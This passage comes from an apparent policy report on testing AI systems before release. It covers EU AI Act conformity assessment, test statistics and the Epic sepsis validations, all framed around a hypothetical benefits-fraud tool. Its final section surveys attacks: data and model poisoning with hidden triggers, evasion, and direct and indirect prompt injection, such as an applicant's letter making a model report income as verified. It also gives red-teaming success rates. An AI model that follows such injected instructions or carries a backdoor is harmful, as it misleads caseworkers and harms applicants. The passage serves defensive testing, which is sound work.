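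Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission, which had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her non-binding request that the Commission press these private bodies to be more transparent. The Court of Justice went further on finished standards in a 2024 case about toy safety, ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

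### Who carries out the conformity assessment?

Before release, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, for which Article 43 provides two main routes.

Under internal control, described in Annex VI, the company making the benefits tool would do the assessment itself, with no outsider involved. It would first check its quality management system against Article 17. It would then use its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it would check that it had designed the tool and planned its monitoring as the documentation describes.

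Under Annex VII, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the AI system. It examines the provider's quality management system and then audits it periodically. It also examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it can require more or run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. A system that passes receives a certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons.

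The benefits tool goes through internal control, as do the Annex III systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and all other non-biometric uses. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often, but not always, requires a notified body.

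The Act relies heavily on self-assessment because, according to its recitals, professional certifiers had experience of product safety but not of the different risks that these systems pose. Legislators therefore limited the certifiers' role, "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to other Annex III systems without a new law from Parliament, but it must first consider whether enough notified bodies exist to do the work.

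A provider that assesses itself knows its system best but also profits from passing it. Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, shows what an outsider might have added. An independent examiner with access to the training data could have asked, before the live pilot, why the share of cases labelled "investigation worthy" was so much higher than the share that caseworkers flagged. The same examiner would probably not have predicted that the bias would reverse. (Whether a notified body that the provider chooses and pays is independent enough is a separate problem.)

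No authority has to see the benefits tool's file before release, so the company's incentive to follow the rules comes, as with liability, from the possibility of a penalty afterwards. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and order corrections or a withdrawal. Breaches can cost a provider up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for a small company, whichever is lower). Unlike a court, the authority can act before anyone has proved harm.

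### Declaration, CE marking and registration

If the company concludes that its tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for that conclusion. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, in digital form if the tool exists only as software. On the benefits tool, the marking would mean that the provider had declared its own product compliant. If a system went through Annex VII, the notified body's identification number appears next to the marking.

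The company also registers itself and the tool in an EU database, most of which is public. As a public authority, the city must register its use of the tool before it starts using it, and may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. It must also assess beforehand how the tool could affect applicants' fundamental rights. The amending regulation lets the city reuse the relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

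### Why did legislators postpone these rules?

The 2026 regulation delayed the requirements by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in its recitals are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures, which together made compliance more expensive than expected. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause.

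Without standards, a careful provider might spend heavily on one way of measuring bias and find a year later that authorities expected another. Providers of biometric systems had a harder problem. Without harmonised standards, they needed a certificate from a notified body, and member states had been slow to set up the system for designating these bodies. If no body could issue the certificate, the requirement would keep a product off the market without making it safer.

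Opponents answered that the delay leaves people unprotected while the systems spread. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and asked legislators to keep it as short as possible. In the example city, 16 months would bring about 13,000 applications. If the tool wrongly flagged 500 people a year, about 670 would wait for money in that time, and a proper assessment might have spared some of them. Also, if a missing standard is enough to postpone a law, companies that dislike the law and help to write the standards have little reason to finish them quickly.

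The official reasons for postponement fit biometric systems much better than the benefits tool. The tool's provider does not need a notified body, and it could set error limits, test for bias and write instructions without waiting for a European standard. The lack of national authorities is a more serious reason for delay, because self-assessment means little if nobody can inspect it. But this only justifies starting enforcement later, since providers could still be required to test in the meantime.

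The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, with the present dates as final deadlines. The adopted text fixes the dates, so the rules will take effect even if standards are missing, unless legislators postpone them again.

The regulation is also meant to prevent a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws covered by the Act, such as those on medical devices, may assess the AI in those products if their existing approval shows they meet certain conditions in the Act, including those on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

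The Commission is responsible for assessing high-risk systems before release if they need third-party assessment and fall under the AI Office's supervision. These systems are of two kinds. The first is built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays. Few systems are likely to qualify, because biometrics is the only Annex III use that can require a notified body, and the first kind excludes AI in regulated products. A typical case would be a face-recognition service from a company that also built the underlying model, whereas the benefits tool would not qualify whatever model it used.

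### Systems already in use

The Act applies to a system released before 2 December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers all copies of the same type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool before then can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment.

Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. If the company sold its benefits tool to one city in November 2027, it could sell the same version to other cities until then without meeting the requirements. The exemption gives companies a reason to release early and then leave the design alone, even when a redesign would reduce errors. It is also unclear how much a learned model must change to lose the exemption. Rewriting it to use new kinds of data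 probably counts as a significant change, but retraining it on another year of applications may not.

### Sandboxes and tests on real applicants

A provider that is unsure whether its system complies can first develop it under supervision in an AI regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a public authority and the provider agree on a plan for building and testing the system for a limited time before release. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required, and may share one with other states. The AI Office may open another for systems under its supervision. If the system processes personal data, as the benefits tool does, the data protection authority takes part.

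The company would leave the sandbox with a report on what it had done and learned, which it could use as evidence in its conformity assessment. As long as it followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it would face no fines under the Act, but it would still be liable for any damage to applicants.

The Act covers tests in real-world conditions but not tests on old applications in the company's office, according to the definition of its scope in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Under Article 60, a provider can run real-world tests outside a sandbox, alone or with a future deployer such as the city. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan, and testing must normally finish within six months, with one possible extension of the same length. Outside law enforcement, participants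 must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

The 2026 regulation extended this option from Annex III systems to AI in many regulated products. For vehicles, aircraft and machinery, which mostly follow their own laws, each member state can decide whether to allow such tests, but must adopt detailed rules before allowing them.

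These conditions would shape a pilot of the benefits tool. The city can lift a wrong flag, but it cannot undo the weeks an applicant went without money. It would therefore be safer to let the tool score live applications while staff process them as usual without seeing the scores. To learn which flags were right, the city would then need experts to check a sample of flagged and unflagged cases without delaying payment. Applicants who expect trouble from an investigation may also refuse consent, so the tool might perform better on the volunteers than on everyone else.

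### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government set out five principles in 2023, among them safety, fairness and the ability to contest a decision, and left regulators to apply them under the laws they already enforce. A British company could sell the benefits tool without a conformity assessment, a declaration or an entry in a register of high-risk systems.

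A British council that bought the tool would still have to check it. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty while trialling live facial recognition. The force had never made sure, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

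This puts the burden on the deployer, the pattern that Yorke found in UK policy documents. One advantage is that the council knows its own applicants. But a council may lack both the access and the staff to test a supplier's model. Ten councils buying the same tool might also each have to repeat the work. The police, too, learned what the law required only after they had scanned the public's faces.

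Colorado came closer to the EU's approach in 2024, when it passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. The law would have required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and deployers to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

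Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limits are. Deployers must tell people when they use such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, deployers must also explain the tool's role and give the person a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments. Colorado therefore still requires some documentation before release, but most of the protection now begins after an unfavourable decision.

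## How can tests show that a system functions as designed?

The AI Act requires the provider of the benefits tool to test it against measures and limits set in advance, but the provider chooses both. A claim such as "the tool finds suspicious applications" cannot fail a test, because it doesn't specify how many the tool must find or how many mistakes it may make. The claim must therefore first be rewritten so that a test result could contradict it.

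### Writing the test plan

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, list what a requirement should state before anyone tests an AI system: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. They wrote the list for AI agents and have illustrated it only with a fictional bank, but it fits the benefits tool well. A plan with invented figures could look like this:

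| Element | Entry for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool finds serious errors in new applications more reliably than the city's present screening |
| Population | All new applications to the city in the coming year |
| Method | Compare the tool's flags with experts' findings on applications drawn at random |
| Acceptance thresholds | The tool flags at least 60% of applications with serious errors and at most 5% of correct ones |
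| Version | One frozen model, with one fixed score above which it flags an application |
| Workload | 200 applications a week, including the busiest weeks |
| Uncertainty | The tool passes only if its results meet the thresholds with 95% confidence |

The choice of measure matters as much as the result. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applications contain serious errors, and the tool flags 800 applications, 300 of them correctly. It has found 60% of the applications with serious errors. Its false positive rate, the share of correct applications that it flags, is 5.3% (500 of 9,500), so it narrowly fails. Yet the provider could advertise 93% accuracy, because the tool is right about 9,300 applications, even though a tool that flagged none would be 95% accurate.

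The test plan has to set the measure in advance, because a provider that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good. The plan also needs a comparison, such as how well caseworkers do the same task. With the same number of wrong flags, a system that finds 60% of the bad applications is an improvement if caseworkers find 40%, but a waste of money if they find 70%.

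### Drawing the test cases

Two testers can measure different accuracy for the same system if their test sets contain different mixes of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so on pictures of German pets the program would be right 90.7% of the time. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results to match this ratio.

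The benefits tool might do well on employees with regular payslips and badly on self-employed people whose income changes every month. A test set made up mostly of employees would then overstate how well it works. The simplest way to avoid this is to draw test applications at random from the city's most recent year. Wiesbrock works on systems that detect obstacles on railway tracks, where nobody has a complete list of situations to draw from. He describes the setting as a structured set of conditions, such as season, weather and track layout, and estimates how often each occurs and how they depend on one another. Software then generates test cases in realistic proportions. A city could do something similar after a change in benefits law, when no past applications exist under the new rules, though the test cases would be only as realistic as the city's estimates.

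A random sample contains few rare households, so a tester can deliberately include more of them and correct the proportions afterwards. Yorke did this with the parliamentary questions in her experiment. She took 60 from most policy topics, regardless of how common the topic was, and then weighted them when she estimated each topic's share of the whole.

The tester also needs to know the right answer for each case. A city has reliable answers only for the applications it investigated, which caseworkers chose because they looked suspicious. Experts therefore have to examine some applications that nobody suspected, or the test won't count the errors that both the staff and the tool miss.

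None of these applications may come from the data that trained the model. Training fits a model to its examples, including their accidental features, so a good score on those examples may show only that the model has memorised them. The training and test data can easily overlap by mistake. For example, if the same family applied twice, and one application went into training and the other into the test, the training data already contains part of the answer. A test set also gradually becomes less independent if developers try 50 versions on it and keep the best, because some of that version's advantage is luck. It is safer to train on older applications, test on newer ones and keep the final test set away from the developers until they have frozen the model. Wiesbrock goes further and wants the testers to work independently of the developers.

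The test should then run the whole system. Cuneo and colleagues insist that tests follow the path data will take in use. For the benefits tool, that path starts with an uploaded form, continues through a search of municipal records, and ends with a score on an investigator's screen. A test that feeds a clean spreadsheet straight into the model will not reveal that the search sometimes returns the wrong person's records.

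### How much does a clean test prove?

Some failures are so serious that the provider hopes to see none in testing. Suppose the failure is that the tool attaches another resident's record to an application, and that this happens to a share p of applications. The chance that n independent test cases all come out clean is

(1 − p)^n

The usual upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

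p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without yet seeing a particular complication.

If a test of 300 cases finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which for the city means 100 applications a year with somebody else's record attached. With 3,000 cases and no failures, this upper bound falls to 0.1%, or 10 applications a year. The true number may be zero in both cases. A tool with a failure rate above the bound would get through the test without a failure less than one time in twenty.

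Clean tests are even weaker evidence for small improvements. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to tests for harmful output from AI models. A run of 520 clean cases is 0.77 times as likely if a system fails once in 1,000 cases as if it fails once in 2,000. Such a run would therefore be almost no evidence that a provider had halved the failure rate. By Kaur's formula, the provider would need about 4,600 clean cases before the result was ten times as likely under the lower rate.

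For ordinary errors, where nobody expects a count of zero, the tester reports a range for the error rate. If the tool wrongly flags 15 of 300 correct applications, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the tester could accept at most 8 wrong flags in 300, or about 130 in 3,000. A good tool therefore has to do much better than the threshold to pass a small test, so a provider that is confident in its tool has a reason to pay for a larger test.

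All these figures depend on assumptions that often don't hold in real tests. If the 300 applications consist of ten near-identical ones from each of 30 households, the tester has effectively seen closer to 30 cases, and the upper bound rises towards 10%. If the tester left out paper forms, the test gives no upper bound on failures with paper forms. If the experts notice only half of the failures, 300 cases with no observed failures are consistent with up to 200 failures a year instead of 100.

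Selective reporting does as much damage. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the provider runs ten such tests and publishes only the best, the chance of having a clean one to publish is about 40%. The bound also covers only the version tested, and only ordinary applicants. (People who design an application to fool the tool are not a random sample of anything, and need their own kind of test.)

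### The Epic sepsis model

A provider can follow all these steps honestly and still get results that do not hold elsewhere. Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

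Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The data covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model calculated a new score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Among the patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) whom doctors had failed to treat with antibiotics in time.

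The gap arose largely because the two sides defined a correct answer differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. In this report's terms, the model could pass verification against Epic's specification and still fail validation on a ward.

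The sepsis model was an unusually bad case, though not the only one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction models at 34 sites. Three models, including the first sepsis model, did worse than the ranges Epic reported. But Epic's model for patients whose condition is getting worse had an average AUC of 0.79, nearly the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Results also varied widely between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one study, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

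In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it during 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had each made this adjustment. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, which shows that external validation can confirm a developer's figures as well as refute them.

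Even so, no single alert threshold worked at every health system. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not learn how many patients the model could not help.

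The benefits tool would face the same problem in its second city. If it still found 60% of bad applications and wrongly flagged 5.3% of correct ones, but only 1% of the second city's applications contained serious errors, it would make 60 correct flags and about 520 wrong ones among 10,000 applications. Only about 10% of flagged applicants would have made a serious error, compared with 37.5% in the first city, even though the tool's error rates were the same. Those rates may also change if the second city records income differently. The second city should therefore run its own test before relying on the first city's results.

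### Does the system work at all?

External validation is useful only if somebody asks for it. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that policymakers too often debate whether an AI system is fair, explainable or open to misuse, but assume that it works. For example, audits of hiring software often check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely mention whether it can identify good employees. They point out that a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

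Raji and colleagues sorted 283 AI incidents from 2012 to 2021 by what had gone wrong. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, failed under real conditions or lacked the abilities their sellers advertised. Because the cases came from a database of reported incidents, they show how AI systems fail but not how often.

A UK case shows what can happen when a buyer cannot check the seller's results. In 2014, the BBC found that some foreign students in the UK had paid others to sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results and had not yet asked an expert about their quality when it began cancelling visas. Experts' later estimates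 of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Some 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions, and 3,600 won. Even a small trial on recordings of known speakers, run before the Home Office cancelled any visas, would have narrowed the range of error estimates.

Sometimes the data cannot support the task. When Idaho built a formula to set the level of assistance for people with developmental disabilities, it had to discard two-thirds of its historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. A better model would not have restored those records, even though AI models have become far more capable since Raji and colleagues wrote. Likewise, an application form may show that someone's stated income is wrong but not whether she meant to deceive. A provider can therefore test a claim that its system finds errors much more easily than a claim that it finds fraud.

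Raji and colleagues named the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical AI and the draft AI Act as partial exceptions to the pattern. The final Act requires performance tests, but a system can meet its vendor's specification without solving the buyer's problem.

### One model in eight configurations

A conventional scoring model gives the same application the same score every time. If the provider adds a language model, for example to sort the letters that applicants attach, the results also depend on how someone words the instructions and interprets the answers. Yorke's experiment with GPT-4o and parliamentary questions shows how much these choices matter. Her eight configurations differed in, among other things, whether they gave the model worked examples, asked it to reason first or told it the historical period.

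The small differences in accuracy between the configurations were not statistically significant, yet about a quarter of the questions received different labels under different configurations. For 215 questions, the label matched the human coders' choice under some configurations but not others. In one question, an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis. Five configurations filed it under law and crime, as the human coders had, and three under social welfare. If such labels decided which office read an applicant's letter, the office would depend on the provider's choice of wording for many applicants, and nobody could tell this from the accuracy figure.

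Results also differed when the same test was repeated. Over five identical runs, the label changed at least once for 65 questions (5.4%), even though Yorke had set the model to its least random mode.

Keeping only the questions on which all configurations agreed could make the system look better, even though agreed labels could still be wrong. When Yorke did this, 908 questions remained, and the accuracy of her default configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0% although no labels changed. The filter had removed many of the hard questions, including half of those about public lands. Excluding "unclear" letters from a test inflates measured accuracy in the same way, so a provider that does this should report what it excluded and why.

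Organisations often plan to send uncertain outputs to a person, so Yorke simulated a rule that referred any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. In the default configuration, the rule sent 36.0% of answers to review, and 83.6% of the rest were correct. When the model had to reason step by step first, the rule sent only 0.9% to review, and 68.7% of the rest were correct, hardly better than with no review. Across the eight configurations, the share sent to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Part of the explanation may be that the procedure read the score at one point in the model's output, which could fall before the final answer when reasoning came first.

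The broad conclusions were more robust. The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, although the top two swapped places under three of them.

The experiment covers only one task and one model, and some of the human labels may be wrong, since they are also judgements. Yorke originally ran 17 configurations, but somebody deleted the cloud storage holding the raw outputs, and usable results survived for only eight. She made the repeat runs about five months later without keeping the model version constant, so changes to the model may explain some of the difference between configurations. She also did not test what human reviewers would have done with the answers they received.

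### Testing the tool together with the staff

Investigators' decisions can matter as much as the model's output. Suppose the benefits tool wrongly flags 500 applicants a year. If investigators catch 450 of these mistakes, 50 people wrongly lose their benefit. If they trust the tool more and catch only 300, 200 do. Testing the model alone would give the same result in both cases.

Reviewers may well miss the mistakes. In Idaho, according to Raji and colleagues, the officials who heard appeals against the formula's results felt that questioning those results was "beyond my authority and my expertise". The AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out, but an official who formally meets these requirements can still defer to the system's output.

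Staff habits can also undo a model's good performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second Epic model silently on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston, without local adjustment. The AUC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, or from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how clinicians see them. Many hospitals let staff mute the alerts for a while. When they simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

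Before release, a city can test how well its investigators work with the tool. It could give them several hundred old applications that experts have re-examined, including some that the tool wrongly flags, without telling them the experts' findings. Half of the investigators, chosen at random, would see the tool's flags and half would not. The city would then compare how many correct applications each group rejected, how many bad ones it accepted and how long the reviews took. The test should also include unflagged applications, because staff who trust the tool may stop reading those carefully.

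The UK government's testing framework, one of the documents that Yorke analysed, similarly recommends testing the points at which a system hands over to a person, how people can override it, and whether non-technical users can spot wrong outputs. But people who know they are taking part in a test are likely to be more careful than they would be on a Friday afternoon with 80 cases waiting, so the city would also need results from a pilot at a realistic workload.

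### Who should set the thresholds?

At present, the organisations under test mostly choose their own measures and pass marks. The 19 UK and 18 EU policy documents that Yorke analysed call for testing but largely leave these choices to providers and public bodies. The AI Act requires consistent performance without saying how to measure it. A guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times but sets no limit for disagreement between the answers. The UK testing framework gives an illustrative pass mark, under which reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. For the benefits tool, a pass mark of 80% would allow up to 2,000 unacceptable results a year. Yorke coded the documents alone, with AI assistance, and they show what governments ask for rather than what organisations do.

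One argument for letting regulators set the thresholds is that providers save money when the limit on wrong flags is lax, while applicants lose weeks of income. A common threshold would also let cities compare competing tools and let honest providers know how much testing is enough.

Those who would leave the choice to providers argue that a regulator knows too little about each use. The sepsis figures partly support this view. When Wong and colleagues set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each health system, it raised false alarms for 4% of patients without sepsis at one system and 17% at another. A national limit of 10% on false alarms would have allowed the model at two of the four systems and banned it at the two made up of large specialist hospitals, where sepsis is harder to predict. Supporters of a limit could reply that staff at these hospitals would be overwhelmed by false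 alarms. Providers could also easily game a single limit. The provider of the benefits tool could meet any limit on wrong flags by having the tool flag so few people that it found hardly any errors.

Regulators could resolve much of this dispute by treating the test method and the pass mark separately. They need little knowledge of a particular city to set rules on how to draw the sample, how many cases to use, which exclusions to report and how to state uncertainty. Without such rules, a pass mark means little, as Wiesbrock's two testers show. Yorke proposes a short record covering most of these points, though nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

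Setting the pass mark means weighing applicants' hardship against public money. The provider's technical knowledge helps to show the effects of each option, but gives it no special authority to choose between them. A regulator or an elected council is better placed to set a maximum rate of wrong flags and a minimum share of errors that the tool must find. Without the minimum, a provider could meet the limit on wrong flags by flagging very few applications. Regulators still have little evidence for setting these numbers, because detailed results from live use, like Amsterdam's, are rarely public. They could begin by requiring every provider to report results in the same form, and set the limits once they have seen what good tools achieve.

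## How is technical security tested before release?

Security testing measures how hard it is to deliberately make an AI system fail. Testers have to attack the benefits tool themselves, because running it on ordinary benefits applications cannot show this.

### What could someone attack?

The EDPS advises EU institutions to protect the training data, the input data, the output data and the model itself. For the benefits tool, the training data are the records of past investigations, the input data are the applicants' forms and municipal records, and the output data are the risk scores. Any tools connected to the model need protection too. If the provider adds a language model that reads applicants' letters and can search municipal records, someone who manipulates the language model may be able to search those records through it.

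Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on AI for NIST, the US standards agency. They treat predictive AI, such as the risk score, separately from generative AI, such as the language model. They also sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage the system's correct working, its availability or the privacy of its data. The main classes could affect the benefits tool as follows.

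| Attack class | What the attacker does | Possible consequence for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Shapes an input so that the model misjudges it | A false application scores just below the threshold, and the city pays it. |
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training data | The next version of the tool misses one kind of fraud because someone changed the old case records. |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model or a component from a supplier | A hidden trigger lowers the score of every application that contains a certain phrase. |
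| Availability attack | Stops other people from using the system | Inputs that take very long to process hold up everyone's payments. |
| Privacy attack on training data | Infers facts about people from the outputs | An outsider works out that the city once investigated a particular resident. |
| Model extraction | Reconstructs the model from its outputs | A fraud ring practises on its own copy, where the city cannot see the attempts. |
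| Direct prompt injection | Types manipulative instructions into a language model | A caseworker obtains records that he has no right to see. |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | An applicant's letter causes the model to report her income as verified. |

The taxonomy leaves out conventional attacks, such as logging in with a caseworker's stolen password, so the provider also has to run ordinary security tests.

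Fraudsters have already tried to fool ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts that used masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. This count includes only the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

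### Why reliability statistics do not carry over

Suppose that one unusual combination of answers makes the tool give a very low score to any application, and that 1 in 10,000 ordinary applications contains it. A random test of 3,000 applications has a 74% chance of missing the flaw. While nobody knows about the flaw, it does little harm, because the combination turns up about once a year. But a fraudster who discovers it can use it in every application he sends. The tool will then fail on nearly all of them, so the 3/n bound from a test with no failures doesn't apply to his applications.

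An attacker can also keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. Even at 0.5%, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a good attacker learns from each failure and can reuse whatever works. On the other hand, the participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which many real attackers cannot.

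### The steps of a security assessment

A security assessment begins with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, what they want, what they can access and what they know. For the benefits tool, the threat model might list a group that sells coached applications, an employee who can edit case records and a supplier whose software the provider builds on. Without a threat model, testers might spend weeks trying to copy the AI model and never check who can edit the records.

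The provider then decides how much access to give the testers. In a black-box test, they can only submit applications and see the results. In a white-box test, they also have the training data and full details of the model. White-box testing assumes a better-informed attacker than most fraudsters will be, but it shows how the tool performs in the worst case. It also covers the possibility that this information leaks. Secrecy offers limited protection anyway, because attackers can develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one.

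According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can typically evade a model with fewer than 1,000 queries. An applicant who may apply once a year and learns only whether her payment is late cannot make that many queries, but someone with access to a web page that shows the score immediately could make them in an afternoon. The threat model should therefore record who can see scores and how often.

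Testers next use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave. Programs can make and revise thousands of attempts with little effort, while people are better at finding approaches that nobody has programmed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a selection of scenarios and found that automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers have improved since, so the gap may be smaller now. Testers also need to try crude tricks. Researchers who examined real attacks on a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages found that the attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping or blurring images, and none of the mathematical optimisation common in research.

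Testers should define what counts as a successful attack before they start. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the attacker's goal for each case and had a program check whether the agent's answer or actions met it. For the benefits tool, an attack might succeed if an application with a false income goes unflagged, or if a letter makes the language model open another resident's record.

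Test results should show how the success rate of attacks changes with the attacker's effort. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when attackers were limited to 150 queries, but only 66% with the largest budget in the study. Either figure alone would mislead a buyer, which is why *AutoPI* (2026) advises testers to report the number of attempts with every success rate.

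A security test that stops too early can miss a weakness. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker ran for 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so they would have passed a 200-round test.

The provider then fixes what the testers found. It can retrain the model, add a filter, or reduce what the system can do. Each fix can cause other problems. Models trained to resist attacks are often less accurate on ordinary cases and can be less fair, and filters also block harmless material. When Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to spot hidden instructions in web pages, the model with the best overall score wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. At that rate, a filter on the benefits tool would stop about 1,400 of 10,000 honest letters. Small detectors that they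 trained for the task did much better, with error rates between 1% and 7%. The provider therefore has to repeat the tests of functioning and fairness after any substantial fix.

Finally, the testers attack the repaired system. Repeating the old attacks shows only that the fix stops those attacks, so the testers need to know what changed and look for a way around the fix.

### Defences re-tested by adaptive attackers

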